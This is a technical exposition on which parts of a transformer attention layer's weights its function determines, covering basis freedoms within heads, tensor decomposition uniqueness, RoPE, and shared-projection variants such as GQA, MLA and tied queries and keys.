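All three exact forms of the QK tensor use the columns of a layer's query and key matrices as factors, but many other sets of columns would give the layer exactly the same behaviour. Before interpreting a factor, we need to know whether the layer's function fixes it.

### The freedom inside a head

Take any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $G$. Multiply a head's query matrix by $G$ on the right, and its key matrix by the inverse transpose of $G$. The two changes cancel in the QK matrix:

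$$(W_Q G)\,(W_K G^{-\top})^\top = W_Q\, G\, G^{-1}\, W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top .$$

The same thing happens on the value side with any invertible $N$:

$$(W_V N)\,(N^{-1} W_O) = W_V W_O .$$

The queries, keys and values all change, but the scores and the head's output stay the same. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ is the special case $G = 2I$. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, treat the QK and OV products as the invariant variables of a head. They list only rotations for the queries and keys because they apply the same matrix to both. Any invertible matrix works if its inverse transpose is applied to the keys.

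Head 1 of the $d = 4$ example has query columns $e_1, e_2$ and key columns $e_2, e_3$. Let $G$ be a rotation by 45 degrees, which is its own inverse transpose:

$$G = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new query columns are $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(e_2-e_1)/\sqrt2$, and the new key columns are $(e_2+e_3)/\sqrt2$ and $(e_3-e_2)/\sqrt2$. Their outer products add up to

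$$\tfrac12 (e_1+e_2)(e_2+e_3)^\top + \tfrac12 (e_2-e_1)(e_3-e_2)^\top = e_1 e_2^\top + e_2 e_3^\top ,$$

which is the old QK matrix. The rules that we read off the columns have changed, though. When the token $e_1 + e_4$ attends to the token $e_2$, the score before scaling is 1 in both versions. In the original version the first pair of columns supplies all of it, and in the rotated version each pair supplies one half.

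The column spaces do not change, so the queries of head 1 still depend only on the plane spanned by $e_1$ and $e_2$.

In GPT-2 small, $G$ has $64^2 = 4{,}096$ free numbers for each head, or $12 \times 64^2 = 49{,}152$ per layer on the QK side and the same number on the OV side. Together these are 1/24 of the 2,359,296 weights in the layer's attention block. *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that this fraction is $1/(2H)$ whenever $H d_h = d$. Subtracting the redundant directions leaves a QK tensor of this shape with 1,130,496 degrees of freedom.

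Even a small redundancy can mislead an analysis. Some pruning methods rank a model's heads by the size of their weights' gradients. Multiplying a head's query matrix by $c$ and dividing its key matrix by $c$ changes these gradients by factors of $1/c$ and $c$. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that such rescalings can produce any ranking of the heads, provided the gradients are nonzero. In 66 comparisons on text classifiers, a model and its rescaled copy shared a median of one of their three top-ranked heads. In the most extreme pruning test, two versions of one model made identical predictions before pruning, but their rankings differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. After pruning, one version had an accuracy of 50.92% and the other 94.84%.

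The choice of columns in a trained model also depends on the optimiser. Morrow trained a small character-level model on Shakespeare and tracked $W_Q^\top W_Q - W_K^\top W_K$, a matrix that changes with $G$ even though the function does not. Plain gradient descent kept the matrix's size almost constant from initialisation. AdamW, a more common optimiser, changed it substantially, most in the earliest layer. Resetting the factors to a balanced form every 200 steps did not affect the overall loss. An optimiser may therefore favour some bases over others, but such a preference would come from training and could not be identified from the function alone.

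### Why the CP form does not fix the columns

A matrix of rank two or more has infinitely many decompositions into the smallest possible number of rank-one terms, but a tensor with three modes can have just one. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2013), in *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of Third-Order Tensors*, call a CP decomposition unique if the only possible changes are reordering its terms and rescaling the vectors within a term. If the CP form of attention were unique in this sense, individual query and key columns would be meaningful.

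The best-known test for uniqueness is a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. The k-rank of a matrix is the largest number $k$ such that every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent. A CP decomposition with $R$ terms and factor matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ is unique if

$$k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2R + 2 .$$

Kruskal's condition for uniqueness requires the k-ranks of the three factors to sum to at least $2R + 2$. The CP form of a GPT-2 small layer has $R = 768$ terms, so the threshold is 1,538. The wide query and key matrices each have k-rank 768 if they are invertible. The head factor $M$ has k-rank 1 because it repeats the same column 64 times for each head, and two equal columns are linearly dependent. The sum is therefore 1,537, and the condition fails by one. It also fails by one in the $d = 4$ example, where the sum is $1 + 4 + 4 = 9$ and the threshold is 10.

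Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so missing its threshold by one doesn't rule out uniqueness. Domanov and De Lathauwer also list a necessary condition, which is that every factor matrix in a unique CP decomposition with at least two terms has k-rank 2 or more. Attention fails this condition whenever its heads are wider than one dimension, because all the terms of a head have the same head vector. As the rotation of head 1 shows, the head mode can't separate these terms, which leaves an ordinary matrix factorisation.

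### Why the block-term form fixes whole heads

The block-term form has one head vector and one matrix for each head, so no head vector appears twice. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018) give a version of Kruskal's condition that counts blocks of columns instead of single columns. The $k'$-rank of a wide matrix is the largest $k'$ for which the columns in every set of $k'$ blocks are linearly independent. For $H$ blocks of equal rank, with linearly independent head vectors, the decomposition is unique if the k-rank of the head vectors and the two $k'$-ranks add up to at least $2H + 2$.

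If the wide query and key matrices of GPT-2 small are invertible, all three numbers are 12, and their sum of 36 exceeds the threshold of 26. Therefore, no other set of twelve blocks of rank at most 64 gives the same QK tensor, even if each block can contribute to several heads.

An eigenvalue calculation shows how to recover the heads. Take two weighted sums of the slices, with weights $c_h$ and nonzero weights $c'_h$. If the wide matrices are invertible, then

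$$\Big(\sum_h c_h W_{QK}^h\Big)\Big(\sum_h c'_h W_{QK}^h\Big)^{-1} = \overline{W}_Q\, D\, \overline{W}_Q^{-1},$$

where $D$ is diagonal and contains each ratio $c_h / c'_h$ exactly $d_h$ times. If the ratios differ between heads, the eigenvectors for one ratio span the query subspace of one head. In the $d = 4$ example, weights $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ give the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1,1,2,2)$. Eigenvalue 1 belongs to the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$, the query subspace of head 1. Any two independent vectors in that plane will do as eigenvectors, so the calculation finds the head but not its columns.

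In some layers, the heads' combined width exceeds the residual dimension, as in the model of Shazeer and colleagues with 24 heads of width 64 at $d = 768$. At most 12 blocks of columns can then be independent, so the sum $24 + 12 + 12 = 48$ falls short of the threshold of 50. A newer theorem in the same paper by Domanov and De Lathauwer covers this case. With one independent head vector per head, the decomposition is unique for almost all choices of factors if $(d - d_h)^2 \ge H$. This condition holds here, since $704^2 = 495{,}616$ and $H = 24$. Yang had earlier used algebraic geometry to prove uniqueness for almost all tensors of this form when $H d_h \le d$.

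Uniqueness depends on the heads having low rank. If $d_h = d$, the left-hand side of the newer condition is zero, and any $H$ independent combinations of the slices can serve as blocks. Uniqueness also fails if two heads have proportional QK matrices, because a single block can then replace both. Trained weights are not random, so a result that holds for "almost all" weights may not hold for a particular model. When $H d_h \le d$, though, checking that the two wide matrices have independent columns is enough to establish uniqueness. If the columns are nearly dependent, the heads may still be unique but hard to separate numerically.

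So the QK tensor determines each head, but not the individual query or key dimensions within it. By the same argument, the OV tensor also determines each head.

### What a singular value decomposition adds

Analysts often choose a basis inside a head with a singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{d_h} \sigma_\ell\, p_\ell\, r_\ell^\top .$$

The vectors $p_\ell$ are orthonormal, as are the $r_\ell$, and the singular values $\sigma_\ell$ are ordered from largest to smallest. Morrow counts the free parameters and finds that these requirements remove exactly $d_h^2$, the same number as $G$ has. If the singular values are positive and all different, the only remaining freedom is to change the signs of $p_\ell$ and $r_\ell$ together, so two people who analyse the same head will get the same vectors up to those sign changes.

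The SVD gives a reproducible result by requiring features to be perpendicular, but this requirement is a convention. Nothing in the layer requires the features that a head uses to be perpendicular. If a head combines two rules whose query features are 60 degrees apart, the SVD will return a perpendicular pair that mixes them. Domanov and De Lathauwer note that, in general, an application may give no reason to impose orthogonality constraints.

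In head 1 of the example, even the convention does not fix the factors uniquely. Both singular values are 1, and the columns are perpendicular and have length one before and after the rotation, so either set gives a valid SVD.

The singular values and the subspaces that the head reads from don't depend on $G$, so statistics built from them avoid this ambiguity. They do depend on measuring lengths and angles in the residual stream in the usual way.

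### From the layer's function to its tensors

The uniqueness theorems assume we know the tensor. To say that the function fixes the heads, we also need to show that two layers with the same outputs have the same QK and OV matrices.

For a single head, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives a way to recover them. Give the layer just one token at a time. The token must attend to itself, so the outputs reveal $W_{OV}$. Then give it two tokens, $a + b$ and $b$, and look at the output for $b$. The difference between the two scores is

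$$\frac{b\, W_{QK}\, (a+b)^\top - b\, W_{QK}\, b^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{b\, W_{QK}\, a^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

The output is $b W_{OV} + \alpha\, a W_{OV}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on $a+b$. Since $W_{OV}$ is known, we can solve for $\alpha$ if $a W_{OV}$ is not zero, and then for the score difference. Setting $a$ and $b$ to unit vectors gives the entries of $W_{QK}$ one by one. The paper's version returns one number per input and needs about $d^2$ inputs. If $W_{QK}$ is known to have rank at most $d_h$, the number of inputs needed is proportional to $d\, d_h$. When $\alpha$ is close to 0 or 1, a tiny error in the output causes a large error in the score difference.

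With several heads, the output is a sum, so we can't solve for each $\alpha$ separately. But Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that if the heads' QK matrices are all different, and the heads' outputs sum to zero for every input of every length, then every OV matrix is zero.

To compare two layers with the same function, subtract one from the other. The result is a layer with twice as many heads whose output is always zero. A QK matrix that occurs in only one of the layers must have a zero OV matrix, and one that occurs in both must have the same OV matrix in both. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, state the resulting theorem for layers that may differ in their number of heads. It has two assumptions:

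- All query, key, value and output matrices have rank $d_h$.
- Within each layer, no two heads have the same QK matrix.

If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads and differ only in the order of the heads and in the invertible matrices $G$ and $N$ inserted in each head.

Uniqueness can fail if either assumption is dropped. If two heads have the same QK matrix, they attend identically and the function fixes only the sum of their OV matrices. If a head's query matrix has a column of zeros, the matching key column can be anything without changing the QK matrix, so the factors have more freedom than $G$ provides. A head whose OV matrix is zero could attend anywhere without changing the output.

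The theorem concerns attention in which every token can attend to every other, but it also applies to language models without RoPE. The last token in a text can attend to all the others, so a causal layer gives it the same output as an unrestricted layer would. In an unrestricted layer without position information, we can move any token to the end without changing its output. So if two causal layers give the same outputs on every text, they also give the same outputs when the causal restriction is removed.

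*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) studies stacks of multi-head attention layers without feed-forward layers or normalisation. If we can observe the output of every layer, $d(2H+1)+1$ suitably chosen inputs are enough to determine each layer's function for almost all weights. For the dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is 19,201 inputs of at most 65 tokens each.

When only the final output is available, less is known about which weights a deep stack's function fixes. In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) solved the problem for stacks with one head per layer and without masks, residual connections, feed-forward layers or normalisation steps. Basis changes between layers can cancel, so Konda expresses each QK matrix in the coordinates of the stack's input and multiplies all the value maps into one. The function fixes the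 re-expressed QK matrices and the combined value map if that map is not zero and no QK matrix before the last layer is antisymmetric.

Uniqueness can fail if a QK matrix is all zeros. Every token then attends equally to all tokens, so they all become the same vector, and no later QK matrix has any effect. Even when the theorem applies, the later layers may be hard to detect. Konda examined derivatives of the output at an input of all zeros. The QK matrix of a single softmax layer first affects the third derivative, but in a stack of four layers, the last QK matrix first affects the 55th. Residual connections would help keep the tokens distinct, so these numbers don't apply to ordinary transformers.

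### Biases and mean subtraction

A few smaller freedoms come from the layer's biases. Key biases have no effect in a layer without RoPE, as the expansion of the scores showed, and in Morrow's training runs their gradients were zero up to rounding error. Value biases only add a constant to the output. Each head's attention weights add up to one, so the value bias $b_V$ always contributes $b_V W_O$, which a change in the layer's output bias can cancel. GPT-2 small has 768 key biases and 768 value biases per layer.

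Mean subtraction adds another freedom. GPT-2 normalises each residual vector before attention by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and rescaling the result. A learned scale and shift follow, which one can fold into the next weights and biases. The coordinates of every input $x$ then add up to zero, so $x\mathbf{1} = 0$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For any row vector $t$ of length $d_h$,

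$$x\,(W_Q + \mathbf{1}\,t) = x\, W_Q ,$$

and the same holds for $W_K$ and $W_V$. This gives $3 \times 768 = 2{,}304$ further free numbers per layer. Unlike $G$, this change does alter the QK and OV matrices, though only in a direction that the inputs never use. To compare two models, it makes sense to remove that direction first.

The 2026 paper by Tran and colleagues does this on the key side by subtracting the mean from each row of the QK matrix, and justifies the step on the grounds that adding the same constant to every softmax input leaves the output unchanged. This justification holds only if the coordinates of every attended token have the same sum, as they do when each token's mean has been subtracted. Without that restriction on the inputs, subtracting the row means can change the attention weights.

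### How RoPE reduces the freedom

The results above still apply when a model adds position vectors to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. RoPE changes them. It divides the $d_h$ dimensions of a head into $d_h/2$ pairs, or planes, and turns each plane by its own angle per token of distance. If $\Theta_\delta$ is the combined rotation for two tokens $\delta$ positions apart, the head's QK matrix at that offset is

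$$W_{QK}(\delta) = W_Q\, \Theta_\delta\, W_K^\top .$$

Stacking these matrices adds an offset mode to the QK tensor. The matrix $G$ must now cancel at every offset, which requires $G\,\Theta_\delta\, G^{-1} = \Theta_\delta$ for all $\delta$.

Suppose head 1 of the $d = 4$ example used RoPE. The head has only one plane, and rotations of a plane commute, so the 45-degree rotation would still leave the scores unchanged. But doubling the first query column and halving the first key column would change them. For example, at an offset where RoPE rotates the plane by a quarter turn, the QK matrix would change from $e_2 e_2^\top - e_1 e_3^\top$ to $\tfrac12 e_2 e_2^\top - 2 e_1 e_3^\top$.

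Complex numbers show why the extra mode helps. Let $a_p, a'_p$ be the two query columns of plane $p$, $b_p, b'_p$ its two key columns, and $\varphi_p$ its angle per token. Then

$$W_{QK}(\delta) = \sum_{p=1}^{d_h/2} \mathrm{Re}\!\left[\, e^{i\delta\varphi_p}\, (a_p - i a'_p)(b_p + i b'_p)^\top \right].$$

A real part is half the sum of a number and its complex conjugate, so this is a CP decomposition with $d_h$ complex terms. The numbers $e^{\pm i\delta\varphi_p}$ form its offset factor. Each plane turns at a different speed, so no two columns of this factor are proportional. Domanov and De Lathauwer cite a theorem that a CP decomposition is unique if two factor matrices have independent columns and no two columns of the third are proportional. We can then only multiply $a_p - i a'_p by a nonzero complex number and divide $b_p + i b'_p$ by the same number. Multiplying by a complex number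 rotates and scales a plane, so one rotation and one scaling remain undetermined in each plane.

The 2026 paper by Tran and colleagues proves the corresponding result for the layer's function. It makes the same rank assumption and also requires that each head's QK matrix be nonzero at every offset and that any two heads' QK matrices differ at one or more offsets. At offset zero, where a token attends to itself, only the symmetric part of the matrix counts, because the antisymmetric part contributes nothing to the score.

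| Change that leaves the function the same | Free numbers per layer, GPT-2 small | Same dimensions with RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible matrix between queries and keys | 49,152 | 768 |
| Invertible matrix between values and outputs | 49,152 | 49,152 |
| Key biases | 768 | 0 |
| Value biases, offset by the output bias | 768 | 768 |
| Mean direction in query, key and value weights | 2,304 | 2,304 |

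Key biases matter under RoPE because their contribution to the score varies with the offset instead of being a constant shift. The last row applies only to models that subtract the mean. Grouped-query attention further reduces the freedom in the factors because query heads in the same group share key and value heads.

RoPE therefore makes smaller units identifiable. The model's function fixes each plane of queries together with its matching plane of keys, so a head of width 64 has 32 identifiable units. A single query column is still arbitrary. Rescaling is also still possible, so the gradient rankings that Kim studied remain unreliable under RoPE.

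The slowest planes are also hard to tell apart in practice. With the usual settings and $d_h = 64$, the two slowest turn by only about 8 and 10 degrees over 1,000 tokens. On texts of that length, mixing the two planes would barely change the scores.

### Aligning independently trained layers

Tran and colleagues (2026) also tested how much these freedoms matter in trained networks. They retrained the first attention layer of six-layer image and text classifiers from several random starts, keeping the rest of the network frozen. They then moved in a straight line from one set of trained weights to another and measured how much the loss rose along the way.

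Matching the heads of the two layers alone left 62% to 91% of the original rise in loss, on average for each dataset and type of position encoding. Also aligning the basis inside each head, using the transformations the theorems allow, reduced this to 7% to 12%. So most of the apparent distance between the layers came from arbitrary bases inside the heads. The frozen layers around the retrained one probably pushed it towards similar solutions. When the researchers retrained entire models on larger datasets, such as ImageNet and WikiText-103, they found no straight line of low loss between their weights, even after trying many head orders and random seeds.

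## Derivation: how sharing or tying the projections changes the tensor

So far every head has had its own query, key, value and output matrices. Many current language models share some of these matrices between heads, mostly to save memory. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, which grows with the number of separate keys and values per token.

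The one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Klein and colleagues trained has $d = 2048$, $H = 32$ and $d_h = 64$. With separate keys and values for every head, it would store 4,096 numbers per token in each layer. Its default design has 8 key-value heads and stores 1,024.

If the key-mode rank of the QK tensor is $r$, every head's score depends on an attended token only through the same $r$ coordinates, so storing those $r$ numbers per token is enough to compute the scores. Similarly, if the value-mode rank of the OV tensor is $s$, what each head writes from an attended token, before attention weighting, depends on that token only through the same $s$ coordinates.

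### Sharing keys and values across heads

**Grouped-query attention (GQA).** Each group of heads uses one key matrix and one value matrix. If $g(h)$ is the group of head $h$, then

$$W_{QK}^h = W_Q^h W_K^{g(h)\top}, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_V^{g(h)} W_O^h .$$

With 8 groups, the wide key matrix has only 8 different blocks of 64 columns, so the key mode has rank at most 512. The value mode has the same limit. The other modes keep their old limits, so the multilinear rank can reach $(32, 2048, 512)$ for the QK tensor and $(32, 512, 2048)$ for the OV tensor, with the OV modes ordered as head, value and output. The CP rank need not fall. If the wide query matrix is invertible and the key matrices have independent columns, the query mode still has rank 2,048, so the CP form still needs 2,048 terms.

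The $d = 4$ example shows the effect on the scores. Let both heads use the keys of head 1, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and keep their own queries:

$$W_{QK}^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row still has a one in at least one of the two slices, so the query mode keeps rank 4. Columns 1 and 4 are now zero in both slices, so the key mode falls from rank 4 to rank 2, and the multilinear rank is $(2,4,2)$. Neither head's scores depend on the $e_1$ or $e_4$ components of an attended token. For the three tokens used before ($e_2$, $e_4$ and $e_1 + e_4$), head 2's scores are now all zero, so each token gets a weight of one third.

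A change of basis in a shared key matrix has to cancel in every head of the group, so Morrow concludes that one invertible matrix remains free per group instead of one per head. For the Llama sizes, this leaves $8 \times 64^2 = 32{,}768$ free parameters on the QK side, compared with 131,072 without sharing. RoPE, which Llama uses, reduces the 32,768 to $8 \times 64 = 512$.

Sharing a key matrix makes some comparisons between heads easier. In a standard layer, two heads can compute the same scores even though their query matrices look unrelated. Within a GQA group, the query matrices refer to the same key basis, so if the key columns are linearly independent, any difference between two query matrices changes the score of some pair of tokens. But heads in a group always read from the same key subspace, so this overlap is not evidence about training.

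Sharing also costs the tensor one of its uniqueness properties. Writing $E_1$ and $E_2$ for the QK matrices of two heads in a group, we have

$$u_1 \circ E_1 + u_2 \circ E_2 = (u_1 + u_2) \circ E_1 + u_2 \circ (E_2 - E_1).$$

For two arbitrary heads, $E_2 - E_1$ would usually have rank $2d_h$. For two heads in the same group, it equals $(W_Q^2 - W_Q^1) W_K^\top$, which has rank at most $d_h$, so the right-hand side is an equally good block-term decomposition. The theorem that recovers whole heads from the QK tensor therefore does not apply inside a group. The layer's function can still determine the heads, because each slice goes through its own softmax. The theorem of Tran and colleagues covers heads that share a key matrix, as long as their QK matrices differ. An algorithm that decomposes the tensor without using the softmax may return mixtures of the heads in a group.

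**Multi-query attention (MQA).** This is GQA with a single group. The key and value modes have rank at most 64, and one invertible matrix remains free on each side. Dborin, in *Tensor Network Attention*, derives it by merging the head and query indices into one and factoring the resulting matrix. In the notation used here, stacking the QK matrices vertically gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} W_{QK}^1 \\ \vdots \\ W_{QK}^H \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} W_Q^1 \\ \vdots \\ W_Q^H \end{pmatrix} W_K^\top .$$

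So without RoPE, an MQA layer can realise exactly the QK tensors with key-mode rank at most 64. A bound on key-mode rank is not enough to characterise GQA, because each head must also stay within the 64 dimensions of its group.

**Multi-head latent attention (MLA).** MLA, which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, first compresses each token to a short latent vector and then gives every head its own keys and values computed from it. Let $P_{KV}$ be the shared $d \times c$ compression matrix, $P_Q$ a similar $d \times c_Q$ matrix for queries, and $U_Q^h$, $U_K^h$ and $U_V^h$ the matrices that take the latent vectors to the width of head $h$. Then

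$$W_{QK}^h = P_Q \left( U_Q^h U_K^{h\top} \right) P_{KV}^\top, \qquad W_{OV}^h = P_{KV}\, U_V^h W_O^h .$$

This is a Tucker form whose core slices $U_Q^h U_K^{h\top}$ have rank at most $d_h$. The maximal multilinear ranks are $(H, c_Q, c)$ and $(H, c, d)$. Klein and colleagues trained a version at the Llama sizes with both latent widths set to 128, so the maximal ranks are $(32, 128, 128)$ and $(32, 128, 2048)$.

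MLA leaves more freedom in the factors than standard attention does. Each head still has its own invertible matrices on the QK and OV sides, and we can also change the basis of either latent space. With latent widths of 128, this adds $2 \times 128^2 = 32{,}768$ free numbers to the usual 262,144. Keys and values share a latent space, so changing its basis changes the factors of both the QK and OV tensors. We can therefore compare $U_K^h$ and $U_V^h$ in the same latent coordinates to check whether a head matches on the same directions that it copies. In a standard layer, we would have to make this comparison in the full residual stream.

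Dborin points out that we can multiply the MLA matrices in two orders. Multiplying $P_{KV}$ by each $U_K^h$ gives an ordinary layer with $H$ keys per token. Moving $U_K^h$ to the query side leaves a single shared key, the latent vector itself, as in MQA with a wider key. The QK matrices are the same either way, so the number of keys a layer computes per token depends on the order of multiplication as well as on the layer's function. McCormick observes in *Patterns and Messages* that a layer without RoPE could go further and store the residual vectors themselves, using them for all its heads. A standard layer at the Llama sizes would then store 2,048 numbers per token instead of 4,096.

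RoPE's rotation between the query and key matrices stands in the way of the second order of multiplication. DeepSeek's solution is to add a separate positional term to the score. If $R_Q^h$ produces its queries and $R_K$ its single key, which all heads share, then the QK matrix at offset $\delta$ is

$$W_{QK}^h(\delta) = P_Q\, U_Q^h U_K^{h\top} P_{KV}^\top + P_Q\, R_Q^h\, \Theta_\delta\, R_K^\top .$$

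McCormick reports that DeepSeek-V3 has a latent width of 512 and a positional part of width 64, so the key mode has rank at most 576 at every offset. The first term does not depend on $\delta$, so someone studying what the heads match on apart from position can work with one fixed matrix per head, which an ordinary RoPE layer doesn't provide.

### Shared dimensions with learned mixing

In the collaborative attention of Cordonnier and colleagues, all heads share $R$ query-key column pairs and the head factor $M$ is learned. With the columns in $d \times R$ matrices $A$ and $B$, and $m_h$ for row $h$ of $M$,

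$$W_{QK}^h = A\, \mathrm{diag}(m_h)\, B^\top .$$

The maximal multilinear rank of the QK tensor is $(\min(H,R), R, R)$ when $R \le d$. Heads no longer have a fixed width. If $A$ and $B$ each have linearly independent columns, the rank of a head's QK matrix equals the number of nonzero weights in its row, so one head may use 5 pairs and another 500.

Learned mixing also changes what the tensor determines. Suppose $A$ and $B$ have full column rank, no column of $M$ is zero and no two are proportional. The k-ranks of $A$ and $B$ are then both $R$. Any two columns of $M$ are linearly independent, so its k-rank is at least 2, and

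$$k_M + k_A + k_B \ge 2 + R + R = 2R + 2 .$$

This is Kruskal's condition, so the CP form is unique up to the order of the terms and the scale of the vectors in each. Standard attention falls one short of the condition because its $M$ has repeated columns.

We can see what happens by changing $M$ in the original $d = 4$ example, with its four different keys, to

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&1\\ 0&1&1&2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

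The earlier 45-degree rotation of the first two column pairs still leaves head 1 unchanged, since it gives both pairs a weight of one. Head 2 ignores the first pair and uses the second. After the rotation, the second pair would contribute $\tfrac12 (e_2 - e_1)(e_3 - e_2)^\top$ to its QK matrix instead of $e_2 e_3^\top$, and its scores would change. The eigenvalue calculation that recovered whole heads now recovers single columns:

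$$W_{QK}^1 \left( W_{QK}^1 + W_{QK}^2 \right)^{-1} = A\, \mathrm{diag}\!\left(1, \tfrac12, 0, \tfrac13\right) A^{-1} .$$

All four eigenvalues differ, so each eigenvector is one query column, up to scale.

Each term has two free scale factors, which gives $2R$ free numbers in total. With $R = 512$ at the Llama sizes, that is 1,024 on the QK side instead of 131,072. After matching the columns of two such layers, we can meaningfully compare them column by column and look at which heads give a column large weights. But if two columns of $M$ are nearly proportional, small errors in the weights can mix the corresponding dimensions. Uniqueness also means only that no other set of $R$ terms gives the same tensor, so a unique dimension could still combine several features that we would want to keep apart.

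### A dense core brings the rotations back

Tucker Attention, the dense-core layer of Klein and colleagues, has shared factors $A$ and $B$ too:

$$W_{QK}^h = A\, C_h\, B^\top, \qquad C_h = \sum_{p=1}^{r_1} U_{hp}\, \mathcal{G}_p .$$

The matrices $\mathcal{G}_p$ are the slices of the core, and each head's $C_h$ is a weighted sum of them. The maximal multilinear rank is $(r_1, r_2, r_3)$, where $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the numbers of columns in $A$ and $B$. Unlike the layers described above, Tucker Attention can reduce the head mode by design while keeping a large pool of directions. The Llama versions that Klein and colleagues trained don't reduce it, since they have $r_1 = 32$ for 32 heads, but their GPT-2 versions do, with $r_1 = 8$ for 12 heads.

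With a dense core, we can replace $A$ by $AP$ and every $C_h$ by $P^{-1} C_h$ for any invertible matrix $P$ without changing any score. Collaborative attention almost never allows this, because $P^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(m_h)$ would have to remain diagonal for every head after a change of basis for $B$. A dense core therefore leaves $r_1^2 + r_2^2 + r_3^2$ free numbers in each tensor, or 33,792 for ranks $(32, 128, 128)$. A single column of $A$ is as arbitrary as a query column in standard attention, so comparisons should use the shared subspaces and the products $A C_h B^\top$.

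Their version of RoPE partly reverses this on the key side by rotating the shared key vector instead of each head's own, so that $W_{QK}^h(\delta) = A\, C_h\, \Theta_\delta\, B^\top$. If the stacked core slices have independent columns, the basis of $B$ can then change only by one rotation and one scaling per plane, as in an ordinary head with RoPE, while the query basis stays free.

Since an MLA layer is a Tucker form, one could also merge its $U_Q^h$ and $U_K^h$ into a core. Klein and colleagues describe this as more parameter-efficient, but that depends on the widths. Per head, the two matrices have $d_h (c_Q + c)$ entries and the merged slice has $c_Q\, c$. With a head width of 64 and latent widths of 128, the counts are equal. DeepSeek-V3 has a head width of 128 and latent widths of about 1,500 and 512, so merging would roughly triple the count unless the core also compressed the head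 mode.

### Mixing heads before and after the softmax

In the talking-heads attention of Shazeer and colleagues, a learned matrix $\Lambda$ mixes the heads' scores before the softmax and another, $\Omega$, mixes their attention weights after it. The matrices that belong to softmax $h$ are then

$$\widetilde{W}_{QK}^h = \sum_{k} \Lambda_{kh}\, W_Q^k W_K^{k\top}, \qquad \widetilde{W}_{OV}^h = \sum_{v} \Omega_{hv}\, W_V^v W_O^v .$$

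The sums may run over different numbers of heads, so a layer can have three head counts: the numbers of query-key blocks, softmaxes and value-output blocks. With 32 of each at the Llama sizes, the maximal multilinear ranks are the same as for standard attention, but the QK and OV matrices of a single softmax can have rank 2,048 instead of 64.

Domanov and De Lathauwer's condition for block-term uniqueness does not assume that each block belongs to one head, so the blocks remain identifiable. If the rows of $\Lambda$ are linearly independent and the wide query and key matrices are invertible, the QK tensor determines each block up to scale. The basis inside a block is as free as before, and the only new freedom is a scale factor that can move between a block and its row of $\Lambda$. The mixed matrices $\widetilde{W}_{QK}^h$ are the right ones for finding where the layer attends, but the unmixed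 blocks can show which parts several softmaxes share.

All this changes if the heads share one key matrix. As Dborin shows,

$$\sum_k \Lambda_{kh}\, W_Q^k W_K^\top = \Big( \sum_k \Lambda_{kh}\, W_Q^k \Big) W_K^\top ,$$

so mixing the scores only amounts to choosing different query matrices, and the layer is ordinary MQA. With a shared value matrix, the output matrices absorb $\Omega$ in the same way. In such a layer a trained mixing matrix tells us nothing by itself. It is the GQA ambiguity again, now with an explicit parameter for it.

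### Queries equal to keys

The remaining ties are between projections within a single head. Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, train models in which the queries equal the keys, the keys equal the values, or all three are equal.

If $W_Q = W_K$, the QK matrix becomes $W_K W_K^\top$. It is symmetric, so without RoPE two tokens give each other the same score. The attention weights need not be symmetric, because the softmax normalises each token's scores separately. The matrix also has no negative eigenvalues, which is a stronger restriction. If $k_i$ is the key of token $i$, then $s_{ii} = \|k_i\|^2 / \sqrt{d_h}$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

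$$s_{ij} \le \sqrt{s_{ii}\, s_{jj}} .$$

A token can therefore score another token higher than itself only if the other token has a longer key vector. Kayyam and colleagues note that the diagonal scores are large, and that rescaling them or changing the softmax temperature did not help consistently.

The multilinear rank can still be $(32, 2048, 2048)$, but the query and key modes now span the same subspace. The transformations that leave a head's matrix unchanged shrink from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections, which have $64 \times 63 / 2 = 2{,}016$ free parameters. An eigendecomposition replaces the SVD because the left and right singular vectors coincide.

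This tie hinders both heads of the induction circuit. Suppose each residual vector records the identity of the current token in one set of dimensions and that of the previous token in another. An untied induction head takes its query from the first set and its key from the second. In the "Ralph" example, the second "R" then matches "alph", whose previous token was "R", and nothing else. A tied head has to use one projection for both purposes. If it gives the current token weight $\alpha$ and the previous token weight $\beta$, and different tokens have perpendicular unit vectors, the second "R" produces these scores before scaling:

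- $\alpha^2$ for the first "R", which is the same token;
- $\alpha\beta$ for "alph", the intended target;
- $\alpha^2 + \beta^2$ for itself.

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, "alph" scores higher than the first "R". But $\alpha^2 + \beta^2$ is at least $2\alpha\beta$, so the token's score for itself is always at least twice its score for "alph". The circuit is still possible, but it needs a workaround, such as making keys shorter at later positions.

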